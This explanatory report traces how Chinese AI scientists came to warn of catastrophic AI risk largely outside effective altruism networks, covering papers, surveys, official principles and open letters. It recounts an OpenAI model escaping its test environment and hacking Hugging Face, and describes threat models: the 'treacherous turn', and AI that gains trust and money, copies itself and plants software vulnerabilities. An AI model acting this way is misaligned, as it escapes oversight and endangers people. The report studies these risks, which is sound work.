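# How Chinese scientists came to warn of catastrophic AI risk outside effective altruism networks

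## The scientists, their institutions and the effective altruism movement

Since at least the late 2010s, some Chinese AI scientists have worried that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. A few senior figures have said so publicly. The best known are Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu; Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy; and Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and its ethics. In Britain and the United States, the same worry spread largely through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA gained few followers in China, so the Chinese warnings need an explanation that is at least partly different.

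### What the warning is about

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. This could happen through misuse, such as someone using an AI system to design a pathogen or bring down a power grid, or through loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

Loss of control sounds less like science fiction than it did before July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Zhang Hongjiang, who founded one of Beijing's main AI institutes, discussed the episode in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). He was bothered less by the amount of harm than by the fact that nobody had built the model with malicious intent. The episode was nowhere near a catastrophe, but the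 claim at issue is that much more capable systems could cause one.

Chinese regulators first addressed problems other than catastrophic risk, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Their immediate priority in those years was "content security", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest account of the Chinese AI safety community and its institutions. Content security means keeping AI output from undermining the information environment that the Communist Party manages.

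The Chinese language makes this easy to miss from outside. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. As Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) explains it, safety concerns human control over AI, while security covers things like content and hackers, and even specialists can't always tell which one a policy text means. One official document ended up with two English titles for this reason. Its Chinese drafters rendered *anquan* as "security"; the American translators of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) preferred "safety". (TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards.)

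Under that standard, a sample of training data or model output passes only if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Developers must reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of its material is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that mainly covers 29 of the 31. Some of the risks, such as bias, leaked personal data and copyright infringement, would be familiar to regulators anywhere, but violations of "core socialist values" head the list, as the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, points out. Follow-up standards from March 2025, which the group also examined, require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. One commercial set of sample questions tests, among other things, whether a model treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. None of these requirements or sample questions concerns pathogens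 or runaway AI systems.

In one sentence, the 2024 standard tells providers to "pay close attention" to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. This is much vaguer than a 5 per cent threshold. An explicit loss-of-control scenario reached an official Chinese framework only in September 2024, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. By July 2026 President Xi Jinping was saying that AI should "always remain under human control".

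Observers disagree about how much to read into this. The China Media Project's researcher thinks Western observers have been too quick to see China converging on their own idea of AI safety, when political control still comes first. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who edits a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, told Sixth Tone that security rules can also serve as a foundation, citing China's registry of algorithms, which regulators might one day use for far more powerful systems. Both could easily be right. In practice, a Chinese text about AI *anquan* is evidence of concern about catastrophe only when it mentions specific dangers such as self-replication, weapons or the loss of human control.

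### The people

Andrew Yao, the most eminent of the group, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Ling Xin's *President Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship* reports that he left the United States two decades ago to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing and later gave up his American citizenship. He now runs Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of Artificial Intelligence. TIME's *Andrew Yao* credits former students with founding the software company Megvii and the self-driving firm Pony.ai, and Yao himself with four AI institutes since 2018. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) reports that in June 2024 President Xi Jinping answered a letter from Yao with public praise. Three weeks later, Yao told a large official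 AI conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

Zhang Ya-Qin came to the subject from industry. According to his official biography, the Institute for AI Industry Research's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he spent 16 years as a Microsoft executive, including a period running its Beijing research lab, and was president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019. He is the founding dean of the institute, which is part of Tsinghua and works on industrial uses of AI. He is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and holds the Chinese Government Friendship Award, which the institute describes as the state's highest honour for foreign experts. He received the award partly for training Chinese engineers.

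Xue Lan is the one closest to policymaking. He is dean of two Tsinghua bodies, Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance, and Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) also lists him as director of the national expert committee on AI governance. A University of Hong Kong profile adds that he is a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but catastrophic risk is only one of his concerns. His July 2026 speech, translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), is mostly about why AI spreads through the economy so slowly. In it he calls for audits, certification and liability rules, and wants people to keep the final say at work, but he does not mention extinction.

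Zeng Yi often raises catastrophic AI risk. He was still at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in November 2025, when he gave the lecture described in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025). By July 2026 he held a chair at Renmin University in Beijing. He also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as a member of the national AI governance committee, which Xue directs, and of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing that July, he said the risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction had always been there, because people had not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. The news site Guancha (观察者网) used the remark as the headline of its report, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Zeng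 concluded that because nobody will ever build a provably safe AI, nobody should let AI make decisions for them.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of three scientists on AI safety, including Huang Tiejun, a Peking University computer scientist and former head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Zhang Hongjiang, who was troubled by the OpenAI escape, held senior posts at Microsoft and ran the software company Kingsoft before he founded BAAI in 2018. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles that included safety and controllability.

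### Their institutions and their access to the state

Tsinghua University is China's leading school for science and engineering, and it also trains officials. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu all work there. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state organisation that runs research institutes across the country and elects the most distinguished scientists, including Yao, as academicians.

BAAI, a research institute with government backing, matters here mostly for its annual conference, where Chinese and foreign researchers meet. The 2023 conference was the first to give a full day to the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. The opening speakers in June 2026 included Whitfield Diffie, one of the founders of modern cryptography, according to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026), a report on the state portal China.org.cn.

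Academics in China have fairly direct access to policymaking. According to Singer and colleagues, professors are often the main conduit for policy ideas: they supply technical expertise and news from abroad, and some advise senior party leaders. For example, in 2021 an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue, produced the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence", which included a call to keep AI always under human control. This happened without a public campaign, two years before the subject became fashionable.

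Scientists with this access face limits on what they can advocate. University presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national ones, and the China Media Project's researcher argues that the party's aims for AI seriously constrain individual scientists. A professor can call for human control, safety research and international rules because these fit the government's existing aims. The government would presumably be much less receptive to a call for the country to stop building powerful AI.

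### How effective altruism carried the concern in the West

EA took shape around 2009 to 2011, when philosophers at Oxford began urging people to give much more to charity and choose charities by evidence. Their early focus was global poverty. The movement took up AI through the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky had been arguing for years, often on the web forum LessWrong, that a machine smarter than humans would be lethal by default. Bostrom gave the argument academic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA readers were unusually receptive because of how they ranked causes. Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's most important funder, still uses three tests: how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and whether more money would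 help. Human extinction gets the highest possible score on the first test, and in 2014 hardly anyone was working on AI as a cause of it.

EA groups at universities then recruited students through reading groups and short introductory courses, which they called fellowships. Interested students could get career advice from 80,000 Hours, an Oxford nonprofit that came to rank AI risk among the most pressing problems. Later programmes taught AI safety directly and paired trainees with researchers. At conferences and retreats, students and trainees might meet grantmakers or future employers.

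Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes. It says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015 on, which slightly overstates its role because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were there first, but the scale of its funding was new. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists both AI safety and the effective altruism community among the causes it supported, so one donor could pay for the student group that interested someone in AI risk and for the nonprofit that later hired them.

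The last step was for people to take jobs, first at small research nonprofits and then at AI companies. Holden Karnofsky was involved in nearly all of this history. He co-founded GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy, and joined OpenAI's board in 2017 when Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, a rival company whose early investors included Moskovitz. By then, people who had first encountered the idea of AI risk on a forum or at a student dinner were helping to write AI companies' safety policies.

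EA was never the only source of concern about AI risk in the West. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, were already established academics when they became worried. The movement added a single system that spread ideas, found recruits, supplied money, arranged meetings and created jobs.

The leading Chinese figures needed ideas and meetings with foreign colleagues, but not everything else the effective altruism movement offered. One is a Turing Award winner with two deanships, who didn't need a job board. Another directs a national expert committee and didn't need an introduction to the government.

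Younger researchers were in a much weaker position. In January 2024 Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who studied how to make AI models' internal decisions understandable, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety. This was partly because he couldn't find enough funding, especially from industry, and had no assurance that the work would help his career. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, had found no major state investment in safety research by then.

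## Early Chinese warnings about advanced AI, before 2023

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in China wrote about machines escaping human control, and most of those who did are not the people now known for it. Of the four best-known figures, only Zeng Yi seems to have published much on the subject before then. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, dates Andrew Yao's first public references to AI safety to around 2020 but quotes none of them. Sheehan's earliest example of a public warning from Zhang Ya-Qin is from the first half of 2023. Xue Lan chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms. Zeng, the Peking University computer scientist Huang Tiejun, and a few philosophers and historians of science wrote most of the early texts. They disagreed about whether a machine smarter than humans would be bad.

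### A viral blog post and a dispute among computer scientists

The idea of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, reached a wide Chinese readership in early 2015 through an American blog post by Tim Urban. Within about a month of the post's publication, a Chinese translation was circulating on the messaging app WeChat. Wang (2015), in *奇点理论*, rather dismissively introduces Urban as a politics graduate with a promotional blog. Urban compared the birth of a superintelligence to an all-powerful god arriving on earth, and said the only question would be whether the god was kind.

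Wang, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, replied that June in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. Readers were asking whether AI had advanced so far that humans could only wait to die, and Wang wanted to tell them what AI could actually do. He complained of wild speculation and hand-drawn charts with no real data behind them. In his title, he asked whether the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, is a scientific theory or junk science.

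Huang had already published an essay on the subject, "Can humans build a 'super brain'?", that January in the newspaper China Reading Weekly. According to Logogram, he saw no fundamental obstacle to copying the human brain, physically or in simulation, and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. Such machines could run without rest, cooperate at any scale and repeatedly improve themselves. Bostrom had used much the same premises to warn of catastrophe, but Huang was hopeful. He expected a super brain to be less narrow-minded than people, and imagined humanity merging into its evolution. He acknowledged that he might be too optimistic, and that nobody could yet tell whether "we'll encounter angels or devils".

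Three years later, in 2018, Huang argued with Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, in the same magazine that had carried Wang's reply. Zhou was clearly the more cautious of the two. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the exchange. Zhou pointed out that recent progress had all been in narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and that mainstream researchers weren't aiming for anything more general. Because he was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), he advised against working on it at all. Huang answered that people couldn't stay content with narrow AI and that nothing would stop the evolution of intelligence.

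### The Peking University paper of 2021

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), by Liu and colleagues, is the most explicit Chinese warning from these years. Its seven authors included Huang and Gao Wen. Gao was a dean at Peking University and the director of a major AI laboratory, and he had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Sheehan finds the paper's arguments "not especially novel" and thinks it matters mainly because of Gao's standing. The title comes from the journal's English edition and again translates *anquan* as "security".

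The authors trace the danger to three sources:

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** If doctors can't see why a machine reached a diagnosis, they can't rule out that some stray or malicious signal influenced it.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The examples are ordinary engineering failures, including a European rocket lost because a number was too large for its hardware.
- **Autonomous consciousness that people can't control.** An AGI could write the rules of its own development, improve itself over and over, and end up far beyond human understanding.

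Only the last of these is loss of control in the full sense. The paper explains it with Bostrom's idea of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI does what people want while it is weak but may stop obeying once it is stronger than they are. Good behaviour in early tests is therefore weak evidence of how the finished system will behave.

The countermeasures vary widely in quality. For the research stage, the paper recommends making models interpretable, putting explicit limits on individual actions, and running a separate monitor that can interrupt a system when it acts against its assigned values. It also recommends common standards for models, training methods and datasets, which would help programmers but have little to do with treachery.

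For AGI in use, they discuss how to give a system safe motives. They say fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics fail because nobody can define "harm" or "human" for every situation, and the rules would have to be right the first time. Goals have a similar problem, since an AI told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles. The alternatives are to limit the system's ambitions, to enhance an agent that already has good motives, or to give the AI a procedure for working out the right rules itself.

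That whole list comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the paper cites five times. Its 23 references also include *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 research agenda from the United States. They include nothing by Stuart Russell, although Huang endorsed the Chinese edition of Russell's *Human Compatible* that same year.

The paper's starkest claim, made in its conclusion, is that an intelligence explosion would by default end in certain catastrophe. The claim has no footnote, but the passage closely follows the opening of Bostrom's ninth chapter, where he asks whether a "controlled detonation" is possible and whether people could set the starting conditions to get the outcome they want, or at least an acceptable one. Liu and colleagues recommend both, in the same order.

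The borrowing may also explain why parts of the paper are confusing. According to Logogram, the paper proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AI human values, then says almost immediately that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult. Bostrom's chapter on values considers candidate methods one by one and finds fault with most of them. In a seven-page paper, it is easy to lose track of which methods he was rejecting.

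Huang and Gao's group mostly contributed ideas about the brain. They expect the first AGI to run on "brain-like machines", hardware that imitates neurons, and four of the 23 references are to Huang's own work. They also complain that Chinese academics and companies concentrate on developing AI and rarely consider whether AGI would be safe. So the argument for catastrophe came from abroad and, as far as the references show, reached them through books, including Bostrom's, which they could read without an effective altruism movement in Beijing.

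The paper belonged to a special issue on AI *anquan* and "autonomous controllability" (自主可控), a phrase that in Chinese policy usually means not depending on foreign technology. The article just before it, *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究* (Zhu and Wang, 2021), is about content security and proposes, among other things, a large-scale simulator of society for practising attack and defence in public opinion. The issue thus presented censorship and runaway superintelligence as two branches of the same subject.

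### What Zeng Yi's respondents thought

Zeng, who had already co-written work with researchers at Cambridge, surveyed people in China to find out how many shared these worries. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, asked 13 questions about "strong AI", their term for AGI and superintelligence together. They collected the answers from May to July 2021, before the ChatGPT boom, but published the results only in March 2023.

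The survey received 1,032 valid responses. About 29 per cent came from AI researchers and developers, 27 per cent from people in other natural sciences, 5 per cent from scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest from people in other occupations. The sample included 63 people with fellowships or similar honours from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence or one of three national professional associations.

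| Statement | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |

Unless many people skipped one of the questions, at least 45 per cent must have said both that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should build it. The two views are easier to reconcile because the survey had no question about how likely the disaster was. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could have given the same answer as someone who put it at 90 per cent.

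Respondents outside the AI field were more likely than those in it to see an existential risk. Asked to describe the risks in their own words, respondents most often mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable, though many also worried about unemployment and inequality. Humanities and social science scholars were the least supportive of building strong AI, with 64 per cent in favour, but there were only 55 of them in the survey, so that is about 35 people.

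The sample can't show what Chinese people in general, or even Chinese AI scientists as a whole, believed. Zeng's team shared the questionnaire online through WeChat posts and groups of friends, so the respondents were mostly people with some connection to the researchers and enough interest to reply. Still, around 700 people, many of them technically trained, called strong AI an existential risk well before the subject was fashionable.

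Zeng and Sun's evidence doesn't support their suggestion that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did. They cite the 89 per cent who chose a date up to and including "after 2120", but that last option has no end point, so the figure mostly counts everyone who didn't answer "never". The foreign survey they use for comparison asked instead for the year by which human-level machines would be 90 per cent likely.

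Like Huang, Zeng and Sun drew on Western sources. All seven of their references are to work from outside China, including an earlier expert survey that Bostrom co-wrote and news stories about Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. They wrote that research on the ethics of strong AI before it exists is not "groundless anxiety". They didn't call for a halt, and noted that most respondents wouldn't have wanted one.

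### "Human control" in the official principles

Zeng also led the team that published the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles on 25 May 2019, according to the encyclopedia entry *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*. These were the first Chinese principles to touch on the subject, though most of the document covers standard topics in AI ethics, such as privacy and fairness. The Principles call on developers to keep improving the "controllability", robustness and reliability of their systems. A clause on long-term planning encourages research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. That was unusually direct for 2019, but the clause only encouraged research and was not binding.

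The Ministry of Science and Technology's Ethical Norms of September 2021 have attracted more attention because their call to keep AI "always under human control" came from a government committee. Sheehan treats this call as the first hint that worries about the most advanced AI were entering policy, but stresses that the norms were soft law from a single ministry.

The same passage of the norms gives people the right to make their own decisions, to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with a system and to switch it off at any time. These are sensible protections for users of a chatbot or a recommendation feed, but they assume that the off switch works, which Liu and colleagues had doubted three months earlier.

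Party leaders had also talked for years about AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan concludes from the context that they mainly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. Scientists who worried about superintelligence could use the same words without political trouble, but when officials used the words, nobody could tell whether the scientists' warnings had reached them.

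Most Chinese work on AI ethics at the time had more immediate aims. *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2021) reviews the principles experts broadly agreed on and recommends combining education reform, ethical norms, technical support, law and international cooperation.

### Arguments that didn't start with Bostrom

Some Chinese writers relied less on Western sources, though none had Gao's access to the leadership. Around June 2018 Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay that treated superintelligence as an existential risk. Ding introduced it to English readers in *ChinAI Newsletter #14* and asked in the headline whether Zhao was "the Bostrom of China". Ding was then a graduate student at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and first heard of Zhao when a friend passed on the essay.

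Zhao proposed three remedies of his own. He wanted virtually unlimited energy, so that humans and machines would have no reason to fight over it, and a kind of bomb inside every AI system that would destroy the system if it tried to change its own programming. He also wanted a new world politics modelled on *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", his idea of a shared global order. The bomb is the weakest of these, since a system clever enough to rewrite itself might well disable the bomb first.

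Liu Yidong, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, approached the problem through technology in general. In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, Liu (2020) worried about "destructive knowledge" (致毁知识), knowledge that can be used to cause ruin. He argued that every existing defence against major technological risks had serious holes, and that trade wars and arms races were making things worse. He wanted countries to compete less and cooperate more.

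In the same issue of the journal, Liu's colleague Wang Yanyu named strong AI as a major future risk that current governance could hardly contain (Wang 2020, *人工智能风险研究*). He argued that ethical codes would fail, companies wouldn't police themselves, terrorists would get hold of the technology, and science recognised no forbidden areas. He called for a specialised field of AI risk research. Such a field already existed in the West, with effective altruist funding, but Wang wrote as though China would have to start from scratch.

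Other scholars rejected the premise. In *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, Yuan gives a Marxist answer to whether AI will rule people or serve them. On this view, both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people use it, which depends on how a society organises production. This position is politically comfortable in China, which calls its economy socialist.

Zhang Bo, who helped set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, warned about existing AI at a conference in Wuzhen in 2022. Logogram quotes him as saying that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He was talking about neural networks that fail in ways their makers can't predict or explain, and his main example of present harm was deepfake fraud. He dismissed the idea that people might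 misuse AI to make weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, so he had a commercial reason to stress the problem.

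## Signatures on open letters and extinction-risk statements, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, Chinese scientists who worried about superintelligence had to write a paper or an essay to say so. That year, foreign organisations began collecting signatures for short public warnings. Between them, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng signed at least six over the next three years, though they did not all sign the same ones. Some of these texts contain much stronger demands than others.

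### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit whose president is Max Tegmark, published the first of these open letters in late March 2023. Its signatories asked AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Zeng signed, and several other experts in mainland China and Hong Kong backed the letter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

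Zeng explained his reasons that May in an interview with the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (2023). He said generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to build large models while hardly any explained how they would prevent harm. He thought six months of preparation was better than none, but not enough. He also said the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change.

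Most of the dangers he described were far more immediate than extinction. He worried about fake information destroying trust, and about people handing decisions to a tool that can't bear responsibility for them. He thought chatbots only looked intelligent and understood nothing. The newspaper's reporter went further, telling readers that the signatories feared AI dissolving the meaning of human life, not machines outsmarting people. That is a strange reading, because the reporter had just paraphrased the letter's questions, which included whether to build minds that might replace humanity and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

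By 4 April, Zeng's research centres had asked 566 people in China what they thought of the letter. About 33 per cent wanted a pause of some kind, 31 per cent opposed one, and 30 per cent thought it wouldn't work, according to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). One respondent called the whole thing "just a show". But 91 per cent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for every large model used in public-facing services.

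This was an anonymous online questionnaire, so it is weak evidence about China as a whole. The decimals are not very reliable either, since the team attributes one opinion to 0.15 per cent of participants, which is less than one person. Still, about 46 per cent of the participants who worked on large models opposed the pause (32 people out of 70, judging by the percentages), although no Chinese company had a model as strong as GPT-4 at the time and a pause would have given Chinese companies time to catch up.

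### One sentence about extinction, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date and proposed no remedy, so Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could all sign it and continue developing AI.

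In the introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that they kept the text short to help people voice concern about the most severe risks, something they had found difficult. The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted more than 370 signatories at release. Three came from Chinese institutions: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center's website later listed Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, but not Yao or Xue.

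### Zeng at the Security Council, July 2023

Seven weeks later Zeng made the case himself in a briefing to the United Nations Security Council. He said the risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" would be present in both the short term and the long term. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this central passage. MIRI, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations.

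He said the long-term risk exists because nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that doing so may take decades. In 2026 he attributed the near-term risk to AI's ability to exploit human weaknesses.

The long-term argument has a gap, because a machine with no reason to protect people doesn't necessarily have a reason to harm them. Zeng came closer to filling it in a March 2024 interview, which MIRI also quotes. He said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, but he attributed to many other people the belief that it would compete with humans for resources.

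If the danger comes from people trusting AI systems with important decisions, the near-term claim is consistent with his view that today's systems understand nothing. According to *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*, he also told the Council that humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons and that the UN should create a framework for governing AI.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also spoke to the Council about AI. He wanted to keep it from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and to ensure that people could press a stop button at critical moments. In the passages MIRI quotes, he mentions loss of control but not extinction, so Zeng was blunter than his government without contradicting it.

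### A paper with remedies, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law were among the 25 people who wrote a much more detailed warning, but Zeng was not. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) explains how a catastrophe might happen. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

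"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" starts from the race between companies, which had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. According to the paper, there is no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. Developers can't fully specify what they want, because the training reward leaves something out and the training data never covers every situation, so a system may end up pursuing a goal that nobody chose. If it were capable enough, it could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across server networks and insert vulnerabilities into the software that runs banks and armies.

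"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" warns that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems, and that this could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". This could happen even if the systems don't plot to take control, because companies and militaries that fear losing to competitors might hand them important decisions and cut back on checking those decisions.

They then make specific demands:

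- **Money.** Companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By the authors' estimate, only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.
- **Proof.** Developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and outside auditors should get full access to a model from the start of its development.
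- **Power to stop.** Governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear.
- **Advance promises.** Until there are laws, companies should announce which safety measures they will take if a model turns out to have particular dangerous capabilities.

Putting one's name to this is a much bigger step than agreeing that reducing extinction risk is a priority. The paper also cites China's 2023 rules on generative AI among the positive first steps by governments, then concludes that such plans "fall critically short". Xue, a government adviser, thus endorsed a criticism that covered his own government's rules.

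The consensus paper has 25 authors, so readers can't tell from it who held each view most strongly, but Xue's influence is visible in one place, the warning against inflexible laws that quickly go out of date. Two of the three works cited there are his own, on what he calls "agile governance".

### Red lines and a prohibition, autumn 2025

All four signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, launched that September during the UN General Assembly. Signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". BAAI, the AI company Z.ai and Zeng's institute, all in Beijing, signed as organisations. Zeng added a comment asking for "unity of knowing and acting", a phrase that goes back to the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming.

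The organisers give examples of red lines, such as bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission and on using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, but say that the campaign endorses no specific line. A professor in Beijing could therefore sign without taking a position on surveillance. The call warns of engineered pandemics and weakening human control, but doesn't mention extinction.

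The Future of Life Institute's second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, is one sentence long but demands more than the first. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The preamble lists human extinction among the concerns. Stuart Russell, who signed, said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That description is generous, since nobody knows whether the conditions can be met.

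Yao signed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, as its organiser, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), announced in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Zhang Ya-Qin also signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. FLI's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covered eight AI companies, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, was the only company head who had signed. A few employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had.

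There is no sign that Zeng signed the statement, but he discussed it with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries excerpts in English. Zeng argued that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could become catastrophic, because the machine's abilities would amplify it. He expected today's standard method of teaching models human values, in which people rate the models' answers, to fail with a superintelligence.

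Zeng therefore hoped that a superintelligence would develop its own empathy and altruism rather than just obey external rules. It is hard to see how anyone could check this before switching the system on, and Zeng asked what would happen if it turned out "super-malevolent". He wanted the world to slow down a bit, but he does not call for a prohibition in the excerpts.

### Texts and a joint appearance in 2026

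On 27 March 2026 Zeng was the only signatory from mainland China on a declaration by The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures. The 16 signatories want governments to regulate AI urgently, mainly because of its use in weapons, surveillance and disinformation and its demand for electricity and water. They mention that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic, but they don't mention extinction.

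The following month, Zeng and Xue spoke at a public meeting on existential risk from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill. The other speakers were Tegmark and David Krueger, one of Xue's co-authors on the *Science* paper. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes the event as a joint warning and reports that all four speakers considered uncontrollable AI plausible and thought current assessments might underestimate the risk. Zeng said that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Xue spoke more about cooperation and proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology.

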